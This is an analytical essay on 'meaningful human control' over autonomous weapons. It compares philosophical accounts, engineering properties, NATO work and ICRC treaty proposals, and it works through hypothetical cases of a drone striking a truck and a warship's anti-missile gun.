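Imagine an army drone system that responds well to everything its commander cares about. It drops a truck from the target list if the crew unloads the rockets, and it holds fire if a family comes out of a nearby farmhouse. Its programmers know that it becomes unreliable in fog, but they assume that the commander will allow for this and that the army's use of the system is not their concern. The commander accepts responsibility for every strike but has had only two days of training and believes the system works in any weather. On a clear day the system satisfies the tracking condition, but nobody satisfies the tracing condition, because the programmers understand the system's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, while the commander feels responsible but does not understand its limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this kind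 of split between programmers and commanders as a responsibility gap.

In a hypothetical case, a commander with months of training knows that a weapon recognises a type of truck by its shape and cannot detect what is inside. The commander wants to destroy rockets, has good intelligence that this truck is carrying some, and signs the order knowing who will answer for it. An hour after launch, the crew unloads the rockets and returns the truck to the farmer it came from, and the weapon destroys it anyway. The strike can easily be traced to the commander, but it does not track the commander's reason for attacking, because that reason had disappeared and the weapon's behaviour did not change.

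If the commander in the unloaded truck example did not care about rockets and wanted every truck on the road destroyed, the weapon would track that commander's reasons perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this awkward result. They discuss a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law, and conclude that both conditions for control hold and that the commander is plainly guilty of an unlawful attack. In their view, control is necessary for acceptable conduct but does not guarantee it.

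That position is coherent if the purpose of control is to make sure somebody is responsible. But it means a callous commander can have meaningful control over a cruder weapon than a careful commander can, which is surely not what the campaigners wanted.

### Four properties for engineers

Engineers need more specific guidance than an instruction to make a system respond to moral reasons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) tried to provide it in *Meaningful human control*, which proposes four properties. The thirteen researchers, including van den Hoven, came from engineering, computer science, philosophy and design, and they arrived at the properties through discussion rather than experiment. Their examples are automated cars and hiring software, so the properties need some adapting to apply to the truck.

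The first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain" that the system must stay inside. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which automated driving may operate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to also specify where a system ought to operate, since a hammer can be used to injure someone but should not be. A drone might recognise trucks equally well on a closed military road and in a village street, but its moral domain could include only the military road.

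The second is that people and software have compatible representations of the task, the situation and each other's limits. Suppose the display marks the truck as "confirmed" because two cameras agree that it is a truck, but the officer thinks this means someone has seen rockets. The label is accurate, but the misunderstanding may lead to a farmer's death.

The third is that people have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take over a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems, which one can write as

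responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

Nobody should be responsible for more than they have authority over, or have authority over more than they can control. The officer who has only fifteen seconds and a red box to go on has full authority to refuse the strike and may carry full responsibility for it, but has very little ability to judge it. The army would have to give the officer more time and information, or place the responsibility with someone who has them, because more authority would not help the officer judge the strike.

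The fourth is a pair of links between the system's actions and human decisions. The forward link requires people who make a morally significant decision, such as setting the score at which software nominates a truck as a target, to know at that moment that they are responsible for it. The backward link requires records good enough for an investigator to trace a truck's destruction back to the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be stricter than the original tracing condition.

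They consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient together, and they provide no measurements for them. The properties still usefully improve on the philosophy, mainly because reviewers can find that a design lacks one of them. The inequality alone would rule out many arrangements with a human in the loop.

### Control by the whole organisation

*Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) combines the Delft account with Ekelhof's description of military planning. The operational level covers how a force plans and approves an attack, and the design level covers whether the weapon meets the Delft account's tracking and tracing conditions.

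Umbrello uses Ekelhof's example of an air strike on a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives the target's coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm and a choice of weapon, all prepared by other people. The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound, the onboard computer suggests when to release it, and satellite guidance steers it to the target. The pilot never sees the target. Umbrello concludes that the pilot lacks meaningful control, and that the debate should be about whether the military as an organisation has it.

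Considering the design level leads to a similar conclusion about a commander with a kill switch. If the commander can see what the weapon is doing but does not understand why, the switch does not give the commander meaningful control, though the designers may have it.

Umbrello argues that each level depends on the other. Careful planning helps little if the weapon behaves unpredictably, and planners who do not understand a well-designed weapon may send it to the wrong place. If both levels are in order, though, Umbrello sees no special problem with a "fully" autonomous weapon, so replacing the pilot over the compound with software would change little. Umbrello thinks more autonomy could even increase control.

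This is convincing about that pilot, but moving control to the organisation revives a problem that the tracing condition was meant to solve. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require one individual who understands the system and can recognise their responsibility. An armed force can collectively know everything about a weapon while each member knows only a part, as with the programmers and the commander in the fog. The pilot example could also support the opposite reform, telling pilots more.

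Umbrello acknowledges that the scheme is weaker for attacks that change as they unfold, particularly those by ground weapons, because planning may not be enough and the design has to provide the control. This is a large exception because a truck, unlike a compound, can move after the planners have finished, and it can also change its cargo or pick up a family.

### The TNO method and its trial with soldiers

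van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, set out a way of working that a defence project could follow. They are researchers at TNO, a Dutch research institute, and their customer was the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Their basic rule is that people make all the moral decisions and machines make none. A moral decision is any decision that affects human values, including privacy and safety as well as life.

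A guided torpedo carries out a moral decision that a person has already made. The person decides less in advance when using a naval mine that waits to detect a type of ship by its stored sound, and less still when using an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. The TNO researchers concede that no clear boundary separates carrying out a decision from making one, and that experts have to judge how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders.

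The method has three phases, which a project repeats as the design develops. During analysis, the team works with soldiers, ethicists and people who represent civilians. They study the technology, work out who decides what and under how much time pressure, and look for points where values conflict, including when things go wrong.

During design, the team may restrict where the machine operates, divide the work between people and machines, or give the machine some capacity for moral reasoning. The TNO researchers plan the division of work with "team design patterns", simple diagrams of who does which task and when. In one pattern, a surveillance drone flies low by itself until a supervisor notices civilians in its video, and the supervisor then decides whether their privacy matters more than a thorough search. In another, someone sets a rule before take-off that the drone may not fly low over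 civilians, and the drone follows it. The patterns can fail in different ways because the first relies on a person to notice the civilians and the second on the drone.

In the evaluation phase, the team uses three measures:

1. Experienced control is how far people feel in control, according to questionnaires and interviews.
2. Moral ability is whether decision-makers had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation to decide well.
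3. Values evaluation is whether people, looking back, find what the team did ethically appropriate.

The researchers tried parts of the method on an unarmed robot dog with cameras, heat sensors and microphones. They assumed it had the abilities they expected such robots to have in about eight years. In the scenario, an explosion hits a block of flats in a fictional country, and nobody knows whether it was an accident or a terrorist attack. One team searches for victims while another secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers. Each team has three soldiers and five robots.

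Eight soldiers walked through the mission on a treadmill in virtual reality. The robot was sometimes out of sight. It searched a house with partial autonomy, helped decide which victims needed treatment first, and lost its network connection. The soldiers described how much control they experienced, and returned a week later for a workshop on the values at stake.

Several participants said that meaningful human control mattered but should not add to their workload, for example by requiring them to approve many of the robot's actions. They felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. They also found it hard to be sure that a robot in view was not an enemy's. In the workshop, they wanted robots to play a supporting role and people to remain responsible. They expected trust to grow slowly and to be easy to lose. They also pointed out that a robot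 with cameras 70 centimetres above the ground will miss things that a standing person would see.

The researchers turned these comments into requirements for the next design. The system should limit how much it communicates with the soldiers and keep them aware of where the robot is and what it is doing. The robot should stay with human soldiers, because it cannot arrest anyone and its appearance warns the enemy that troops are near. It should also be able to follow instructions prepared for foreseeable changes of plan, and the army should perhaps not use it on missions that require silence.

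The trial was a reasonable way to find requirements, but it cannot show that the method produces control. It had only eight participants, and the researchers report the participants' comments without scores or a comparison with another design. Nobody had to decide about killing. The most useful finding is that the soldiers wanted more information and fewer requests for approval, which counts against the assumption that adding approvals adds control.

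A feeling of control can also be mistaken. An officer might feel fully in control of software that has learned to look for canvas. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of automated driving, checks drivers' answers to questionnaires against measurements of their behaviour, and cites an earlier study that did something similar with firefighting robots. A military trial could likewise compare how confident officers feel with how often they notice that the truck is empty.

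### NATO's research groups

NATO researchers have been working on the same problem, some of them in groups that van Diggelen chairs. The exploratory team HFM-ET-178 came first, then the research task group HFM-330, which worked on the subject for four years. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory describe how the thinking developed.

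In an early NATO report, Boardman and Butcher defined human control as the ability to make "timely, informed choices" that influence AI-based systems and enable the best possible operational outcomes. They included two aims in this. Meaningful control serves legal and ethical obligations, and effective control serves military performance. The exploratory team then identified six dimensions of control:

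- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- the ability to change what the system does, either live or by setting limits in advance
- time to decide and intervene
- an adequate understanding of the situation
- an adequate understanding of the system
- the ability to predict the system's behaviour and how the environment will affect it

HFM-330 later adopted a slightly different working description, under which people can make informed choices in time to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one. This improves on Boardman and Butcher's wording, which ties control to the best operational outcome. An officer who calls off the strike because of the family may lose the rockets but has clearly exercised control. The later description allows for that decision because it also includes preventing harm.

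The dimensions also help identify what Boardman and McNeish call "nominal human control", in which a force includes a person mainly to satisfy policy or to take the blame. Such a person may formally have complete freedom of choice but hardly any time or understanding.

NATO has not yet turned the dimensions into an accepted test. Its Science and Technology Organization (STO) called for "robust evaluation metrics" in its summary of a symposium on control in information warfare. STO released a further report on human control on 14 January 2026, according to the trade publication GovConExec. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* describes a model from that report of how different methods of control interact.

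### A requirement that a system could fail

Nozick's two conditions suggest that, in a proper test, evaluators would show the system pairs of nearly identical situations that differ in one morally relevant fact. The following requirement is an example for the truck, and an armed force could choose other numbers.

If a crew visibly unloads the rockets from a truck that the system has nominated, the system shall withdraw the nomination and tell the officer why within ten seconds. To test this requirement, evaluators use 300 pairs of films that the developers have never seen. In one film of each pair, the crew unloads the rockets. In the other, the same crew unloads something else and leaves the rockets on board. To pass, the system must withdraw the nomination in time in all 300 films in which the rockets are unloaded, and keep it in at least 285 of the other 300.

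The paired films test whether the software relies on shortcuts. Software that had learned to recognise canvas would keep nominating the truck after the rockets had gone. Software that withdrew every nomination as soon as anyone approached a truck would fail on the other films.

If the system missed one unloading in a hundred, it would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 independent films without a miss. No misses in 300 films is therefore fairly good evidence that the true miss rate is below 1 per cent in situations like those in the films. At exactly 1 per cent, the system would still keep about ten empty trucks on the list for every thousand that crews unloaded. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, and under the forward link proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, that person would have to know they are responsible for the decision.

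Passing the test would show only that the system tracks one fact. To test tracing, evaluators could ask the officers who will use the system to predict how it will respond to new films, including some shot in fog. An officer who wrongly expects it to work in fog should not yet have authority over it.

### When commander, lawyer and state disagree

The sample requirement assumes that everyone has the same reason for attacking the truck. Suppose instead that the commander wants to strike tonight, before the enemy fires the rockets. The legal adviser thinks the expected harm to the family is excessive, and the government has told its forces to avoid strikes near homes. A system cannot respond to all three by doing what each wants.

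Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons count. They require only that the reasons be human and relevant, and these can come from designers, legislators and policymakers as well as operators. Designers therefore don't know whose reasons a weapon must respond to, and almost any weapon can pass if the evaluator chooses a person whose reasons it already responds to.

One reply is to rank the reasons. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a study of Tesla drivers, describes earlier work that sorted a driver's reasons into moral ones such as obeying regulations, strategic ones such as getting home, tactical ones such as overtaking, and operational ones such as steering. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can serve the reasons closest to the action and fail the more distant ones. A missile that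 hits the truck the operator marked serves the operator's immediate reason, even if the strike defeats the government's aim of protecting the people in the farmhouse.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest something like a ranking for cars, which should always obey the public traffic rules but perhaps not a driver's personal interpretation of them. For weapons, the law and the government's orders could set limits within which the commander is free to choose. In the example, the system would not offer a strike near the farmhouse. This works when the limits are clear, but not when the commander and the lawyer accept the same rule on proportionality and disagree about whether this family's lives outweigh these rockets. The system can then only pass the question to whoever has the authority to settle it.

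Another reply is that a system must respond to the reasons people ought to act on, whatever motivates them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* sets out an argument for this view. It would deal with the callous commander, because a weapon that does not distinguish a rocket truck from a farmer's truck would fail the test even if its user did not care about the difference. The drawback is that evaluators must agree on which reasons are good before they can say who has control. This is probably manageable within one country's armed forces, since the government already has to decide which laws and orders bind its soldiers. Rival states that disagree about the law would also disagree about control.

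### How much is enough

Tracking and tracing both come in degrees. A system may respond to unloaded rockets in 90 or 99 per cent of cases, and a commander may understand it well or only roughly. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say none of their properties is all-or-nothing, and that it is still unknown how much control is sufficient in a given context. A critic could fairly object that the theory has moved the dispute from what counts as "meaningful" control to how much control is "sufficient".

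The usual reply is that rules often set a threshold on a continuous scale, as legal alcohol limits for drivers do. The comparison is fair, but control involves several quantities rather than one. The officer with fifteen seconds might understand the software perfectly and be free to refuse, yet have no time to think, and a high average across the six NATO dimensions would hide this. A separate minimum for each dimension would avoid the problem. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues partly support this idea, since they hold that a system completely lacking one of their properties is not under meaningful human control.

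The minimum can also vary with the stakes, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect a care robot to respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. The theory cannot supply the figures, so governments and weapon reviewers would have to choose and defend them.

### Battlefields that nobody tested

The 300 pairs of films give no evidence of how the system would treat a crew that unloads its rockets inside a barn. The 5 per cent calculation is valid only if real situations resemble the test films, and an enemy has good reason to make them differ. An enemy who learned how the system worked might put rockets in ambulances or paint fake ones on the road.

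No examination prepares a human officer for everything either, but an officer who sees villagers waving bedsheets at a drone may realise they are trying to surrender or warn someone, even if training never covered it. The TNO researchers did not expect their robot to cope with an unpredictable world as people can. More capable AI may recognise more of these situations, but its wider range of behaviour also makes it harder to test. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that AI agents make both tracking and tracing more demanding than the original account allowed for.

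The most practical reply is to keep the system out of situations that nobody has tested. The TNO researchers cite Goalkeeper, a naval gun system that fires autonomously only on open water and against fast incoming missiles, where its targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. An army cannot control where enemy trucks drive, so this approach suits the sea much better than a farming district.

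It also requires some way of knowing when the system has left the conditions it was tested in. If the software has to detect this, it may fail for the same reason it misjudged the truck. A geographic boundary or a time limit does not depend on the software interpreting its surroundings correctly, although a family can still drive into the area before the time runs out.

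## Conditions proposed by researchers and the Red Cross

Several proposals specify the conditions under which armed forces may use a given system, rather than defining control. These operational conditions are stated limits and duties that people can check without first agreeing on what control means. They might cover the type of target, the area, the length of the mission, the time for review or the means of stopping the weapon. For example, an army can set a boundary or a time limit for a weapon, and an inspector can check afterwards whether the weapon stayed within it.

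The group Article 36 made the phrase "meaningful human control" popular, but it now wants more specific obligations. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, which covers the Geneva talks, Article 36 described both that phrase and "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as an "overarching shorthand" that needs such obligations to give it substance.

The main advantage of setting conditions is that states can agree on them even when they disagree about terms. The United States opposes "meaningful human control" and forty-two other states have called for it, but all of them could accept a rule that a ship's gun may fire by itself only at incoming missiles. Conditions also give weapon reviewers grounds to reject a design. Limits still work when people make mistakes, because a weapon that shuts down after twenty minutes cannot attack after that, even if its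 crew has forgotten about it.

The drawback is that a condition usually describes the weapon, the place or the procedure, so an inspector can learn little from it about what the commander was thinking. A twenty-minute limit is the same for a commander who studied the road all morning and for one who never looked at it. A list of conditions also covers only what its drafters thought of, whereas even a vague principle applies to weapons not yet invented.

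### Five levels and a strict default

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Amoroso and Tamburrini deal with unforeseen weapons by setting a strict default and letting states agree on exceptions. Horowitz and Scharre had criticised the committee's demand for "full" awareness of the target area. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a more flexible standard, in which they derive a role for people from each of three common objections to autonomous weapons.

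One objection to autonomous weapons is that they would break the law by mistake, so a person has to act as a fail-safe. Image-recognition software has misidentified a school bus as an ostrich and a turtle as a rifle, errors that almost any soldier would have caught. Even software that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers overall may benefit from a human check, because people and machines tend to make different mistakes. The check only works if the person sees roughly what the sensor recorded, because an officer shown only the label "rifle" would not know that the object was a turtle.

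Another objection is that there may be nobody to hold responsible for an unlawful strike, so a person must take part in a way that lets a court hold them responsible. The remaining objection concerns human dignity, so a moral agent must make any decision that affects people's lives, bodies or property.

To describe how people and machines can share the work, Amoroso and Tamburrini slightly modify a scale by Noel Sharkey, a robotics researcher:

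- L1: a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- L2: a program suggests several targets and a person chooses which to attack.
- L3: a program selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack.
- L4: a program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can override it.
- L5: a program selects and attacks targets in line with goals that people set beforehand, and nobody is involved after that.

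The default for every weapon is L1 or L2. States could accept less control for particular uses by writing each exception as an if-then rule. The "if" part covers the weapon's purpose, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part gives the level of control required in that case.

L3 may be enough for deliberate targeting, because people have chosen the target during planning. It may also be enough for targets that turn up during a mission, if the surroundings are simple and a person confirms that no civilians are there. L4 may be acceptable for systems that defend vehicles or sites with people in them, such as the American Phalanx gun, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS. Loitering (circling an area in search of targets), swarming and behaviour learned from data make a weapon harder to predict, so they push the required level back towards L1 and L2. Amoroso and Tamburrini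 reject L5 as incompatible with meaningful human control.

They argue for this differentiated scheme because a single standard would be either too permissive or too strict. Treating control during planning as always sufficient would allow a weapon to operate without further human control after launch, even in a town full of civilians, while rejecting all autonomy would require states to scrap missile defences that hardly anyone objects to.

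They later narrowed the L4 exception to defensive systems that fire at objects, and slightly relaxed the rule on L5. A weapon may pick its own targets if its area and time are so limited that its choices can clearly be traced to a person. For example, an officer who fires a salvo at a particular column of tanks has in effect chosen every tank, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. A missile that searches a map area for targets does not qualify, because nobody has chosen what it will find there. Some armed forces have also been uneasy about such missiles. The British Brimstone missile originally worked only in this way, which the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow. In 2007 the Royal Air Force therefore urgently requested a version that let a person select the target with a laser.

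The strict default is the best feature of the model. A government with a new kind of weapon would have to persuade other states to allow an exception, and until then a person would have to choose each target. It is also the feature military powers are least likely to accept. They would probably refuse to sign until the treaty contained every exception they wanted, so the negotiation would be about the exceptions.

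The levels describe who does what, but a reviewer can learn very little from them about how well anyone does it. An officer who has fifteen seconds to choose one of four trucks on a screen is at L2, which counts as a high level of control, but may know no more than an officer who has fifteen seconds to approve one truck at L3. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly anticipate this problem by including separate sections on training and design in their proposed treaty. These would require states to teach users the software's limits and to build systems that give operators usable information and the reasons for each suggestion.

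### What the commander has to know and do

Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) is closer to a commander's daily work. It combines five elements on which earlier accounts of control overlap: awareness, weaponeering, context control, predictability and accountability. The links between these elements are as important as the elements themselves.

A commander might release a weapon for twenty minutes over a closed military road, with a target profile meant to fit only a heavy tracked launcher. Awareness, one of the proposed conditions, means understanding how the weapon works and what its effects are, and knowing what else is in the area. In this case, the commander might learn that the sensor cannot tell a launcher from a tracked bridge-layer, and that friendly engineers are driving one nearby.

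Awareness then informs two sets of choices. The first is weaponeering, in which the commander decides which weapon to use and how, and might now prefer one that an operator can steer. The second is context control, which means shaping the circumstances in which the weapon operates, for example by keeping the engineers off the road or cutting the mission to ten minutes. Awareness and context control together allow the commander to predict what the weapon will do. Prediction supports accountability, because a conviction for a serious violation may depend on showing knowledge or intent. A commander who could not have known what the weapon would hit has a defence, but that defence is much harder to raise if the commander made an informed prediction.

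A failure early in this chain undermines every later step. Kwik lists three ways awareness can fail. Users may not understand the system, may lack information about its surroundings, or may trust it too much because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking or to miss what the machine does not report. If nobody tells the commander about the bridge-layer, a short mission will still reduce the danger to the engineers, but only by luck.

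This approach is practical because staff already do much of the work. They choose weapons and estimate effects in phase three of NATO's cycle, so a force could add questions about software to an existing procedure. But awareness and predictability are matters of degree and depend partly on what the commander understands. A reviewer can measure the road and time the mission, but has to test or question the commander to find out whether they understood the sensor.

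### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its users

Other conditions can be checked without questioning the commander. In 2020 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC sorted limits on autonomous weapons into three groups: limits on the weapon, limits on the environment and requirements for how people and the machine interact. The grouping is useful because strict conditions in one group can partly make up for weak ones in another. For example, a crew that cannot recall a weapon after releasing it can limit its use to areas with no people.

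The ICRC's current list fits under the same three headings. For the weapon, it wants states to limit the type of target, the duration and area of operation, and the number of attacks the weapon can make. For the environment, it wants states to use such weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. For interaction, it wants users to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off, to the maximum extent feasible. Where this is not feasible, the ICRC says the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

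These limits follow from the ICRC's view that the commander has to judge every possible strike when activating the weapon. Nobody could do this for a weapon that operates across a province for a week, because too many things could trigger it. Together, the limits reduce the possible strikes to a number that a person can reasonably think through.

The limit on targets would have the largest effect. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships, military radars and missiles. Other objects are military only because of their location, their use or what the enemy intends to do with them, and their status can change while the weapon is in the air. A weapon that recognises the sound of an enemy submarine is unlikely to sink a merchant ship, but one that recognises a type of utility truck that soldiers have taken over may well hit the same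 type of truck carrying fleeing civilians.

Under this rule, no autonomous weapon could attack the truck beside the farmhouse, even if the truck was carrying rockets and the weapon had excellent sensors. A drone crew could still attack it after looking. The rule does to some extent reward enemies who fight from civilian vehicles, as an armed force might complain, but existing law already makes such enemies harder to attack for the same reason.

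The ICRC also wants to ban outright autonomous weapons that are aimed at people and those whose functioning and effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, because activating one of the latter is like firing blind. It does not want to prohibit all autonomous weapons, as Gisel stressed on its behalf in August 2026, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

It is not entirely clear how many weapons the ban on unpredictable systems would cover. The ICRC is most worried about weapons whose software keeps learning after activation, and about swarms that behave in ways nobody planned. But it also lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable, which read literally would include almost any weapon with modern image recognition. The ban's scope depends heavily on what "explain" means. Engineers often cannot explain why a network recognised a particular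 ship, though they may be able to predict very well how often it will recognise one. In its more detailed account, the ICRC asks users to understand the sensors, the target profile, the likely effects and the risk of error. A system that stopped learning before its final tests could perhaps meet that standard.

Amoroso and Tamburrini make human selection of each target the default, whereas the ICRC accepts any weapon that avoids both bans and stays within the limits. Those limits are so narrow that the two schemes often lead to the same result, but they would treat an unexpected new weapon differently. Under the ICRC's scheme, the weapon's critics would have to show that it breaks one of the rules, while under Amoroso and Tamburrini's, its makers would have to obtain an exception.

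### A ship under missile attack

In a hypothetical case, a warship in the open ocean has a gun that tracks incoming missiles and, once the crew switches it on, fires at them by itself. An operator watches and can stop it. The radar detects a missile 24 kilometres away flying at 300 metres per second, so the ship has 80 seconds before impact. If six missiles arrive together and an officer needs 15 seconds to approve fire at each, the approvals alone take 90 seconds.

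The gun can be acceptable under all three proposals, but each depends on different facts. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept L4 because the gun defends a ship with people on board and the operator can override it, but only if other states have agreed to the exception. Until they do, the default would require a person to choose each missile, and the ship would probably sink. Kwik's scheme requires the captain to know what the gun can recognise, keep friendly aircraft away from it and be able to predict what it will hit. The gun meets the limits in the SIPRI and ICRC grouping because it fires only at missiles and at short range, no civilians are nearby, and someone can switch it off.

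The proposals lead to different results if a fighter jet with a pilot attacks the ship. Neither the ICRC's limit on targets nor its ban on weapons aimed at people rules out firing, because the ICRC counts fighter jets as military objectives by nature and the gun's target profile represents an aircraft. The 2019 version of Amoroso and Tamburrini's model also allows firing, because its exception depends on what the gun defends. In their later version, the exception depends on what the gun attacks and treats vehicles with people in them differently from empty ones, so a person would have to approve the shot. The crew may have time for that if the jet comes close enough to drop bombs, but if it releases a missile and turns away, they have to stop the missile, as in the original case.

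The proposals again give different answers if the ship enters a narrow strait under a busy air route. The ship would no longer meet the ICRC's limit on the environment, so the crew would have to switch the gun to a mode in which a person approves each shot, and accept a greater risk of being hit. Amoroso and Tamburrini's 2019 exception for crewed ships does not mention civilians, although states could add a condition about location when they wrote the rule. Under Kwik's elements, the captain could narrow the arc in which the gun fires and warn aircraft off, and might still be able to predict the gun's behaviour well enough to leave it on. The ICRC's answer is the safest for airline passengers, but it is also the one a navy would be most tempted to ignore, because a ship may need the gun most in a strait.

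A change of captain can matter as much as a change of place. Suppose the new captain does not know that the gun sometimes mistakes the ship's own returning helicopter for a missile. An inspector who checked only the target type, the range and the stop button would find nothing wrong, because none of these has changed. Kwik's scheme detects the fault at its first step. The other two proposals detect it only through their additional requirements. Amoroso and Tamburrini require training, and the ICRC requires that the user be able to predict the weapon's effects.

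Finally, a missile at 900 metres per second would cover the 24 kilometres in about 27 seconds. The operator could still press stop but would hardly have time to identify a reason to do so. The gun would be nominally at L4 but close to L5 in practice. It might still pass Amoroso and Tamburrini's later test, since a short-range gun that is on for a few minutes does only what the captain switched it on to do. The ICRC requires supervision as far as feasible, so it could accept the gun if it switched itself off. The ICRC also says that a weapon's speed does not excuse the attacker from taking precautions. If a slower weapon would do the job and let a person intervene, the law may require the attacker to use it, though a ship with 27 seconds left probably has no such weapon.

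### Weapons aimed at people

The ICRC's proposed treaty wording would prohibit autonomous weapons that react to "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) gives three reasons. First, it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violating the law of armed conflict. Second, police forces might also adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort when absolutely necessary. Third, armed groups and criminals could acquire or modify them.

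Most of the argument rests on the first reason. It is unlawful to attack soldiers who are surrendering or whose wounds have left them defenceless, and a soldier's status can change within seconds. The ICRC gives the example of one soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands, and another who is about to shoulder a rifle and fire. Their movements may look similar to a sensor. Even people disagree about some signals, such as a white flag, which Belgium and France treat as surrender and Canada and the United States treat as a wish to negotiate. A swarm that could not recognise surrender might kill everyone in a position, including those who had given up, and fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors is itself unlawful.

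The law allows artillery even though its crews do not see surrendering soldiers either, and an opponent could cite this in defence of autonomous weapons. But an artillery crew chooses a place and a time and can stop when a report of surrender arrives, while an autonomous weapon picks out an individual at close range at a moment that nobody chose, and may do so many times. An opponent could also argue that sensors will improve. If software eventually recognised surrender more reliably than frightened soldiers do, this part of the case would be much weaker.

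Supporters of the ban would still have the argument from dignity, which better sensors do not answer. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert who warned that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". But this argument goes further than the ICRC wants, because it also applies to an autonomous weapon that destroys a tank and kills its crew without anyone having chosen them. The line between people and objects is easier to defend on legal grounds. A soldier may stop being a lawful target at any moment, while a tank stays a military objective for hours. Even this defence is imperfect, because the crew may climb out to surrender just before the weapon hits the tank.

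In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) also observes that the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" and no better outcomes for civilians. This is a good reason to doubt that advanced weapons automatically reduce harm to civilians, but it is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because the ICRC says armed forces have mostly used those against missiles, radars and warships.

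The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would restrict today's armed forces fairly little, and it does not cover remote-controlled weapons. A sentry gun that needs an operator's approval for each shot does not meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon system. Amoroso and Tamburrini reach a similar result. The later version of their proposal allows L3 control, in which software selects the target and a human must approve the attack, to be used against people in places such as deserts, where the operator can check whether anyone is wounded or surrendering.

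States have not accepted the proposal. In August the ICRC objected that the Geneva group's draft did not ban weapons aimed at people and no longer limited targets to military objectives by nature, but it still considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. On 20 November the ICRC (2026) regretted that the Review Conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric (2026), took the matter to the UN Security Council four days later. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's blog on 3 December, called again for a specific ban.

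### Filling in the form without thinking

The main objection to all these proposals is that a force could meet every condition without anyone exercising judgment. Suppose a treaty contains the ICRC's whole list, and a commander is about to release a weapon against tanks. The commander completes the form by copying yesterday's entries for target, area, duration and number of attacks, along with the "none" under civilians, and doesn't think about this attack. The supervisor, who is responsible for forty weapons, doesn't think about it either.

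Part of the objection fails because paperwork cannot satisfy a condition that depends on the facts. If refugees have entered the area since yesterday, the commander has broken the rule on civilians, even if the form lists none. The objection is harder to answer when every entry is true: the area contains only tanks and no civilians, the weapon will run for twenty minutes, and the stop button works. A tank still matches the target profile if its crew is surrendering or an earlier strike has disabled it. A commander who thought about the attack might have asked about both possibilities.

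The ICRC replies that its limits add to existing law without replacing any of it. In its view, a technical feature such as a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. The commander who copied the form may therefore have obeyed the new treaty and still have broken existing law. In recommendations first made in 2021, the ICRC (2022) states that limits on duration, area and scale are meant partly "to enable human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack".

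This reply is correct about the law, but limits only "enable" the commander to think about the attack and do not ensure that the commander does. If the form was in order and nothing went wrong, an investigator would also find it hard to prove that the commander had failed to think.

Conditions on people could close some of this gap. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose training and Kwik proposes awareness. Both conditions concern what users understand, but either can become a formality, such as a certificate from a two-day course. An armed force could check understanding more directly by including missions in its exercises that a careful commander should refuse, such as one in which a late report mentions surrendering crews, and counting how many commanders refuse them. This would show which commanders read the reports in exercises, but it would not prove that they do so after three nights without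 sleep.

The history of landmines partly supports the objection. According to the ICRC, states tried conditions first. A 1980 protocol restricted mines, and a stricter 1996 version required measures such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. Most states decided that this was not enough for mines that a person sets off and banned those in 1997, but they kept relying on conditions for anti-vehicle mines. Conditions therefore proved inadequate for weapons that react to people, which strengthens the case for the ICRC's ban.

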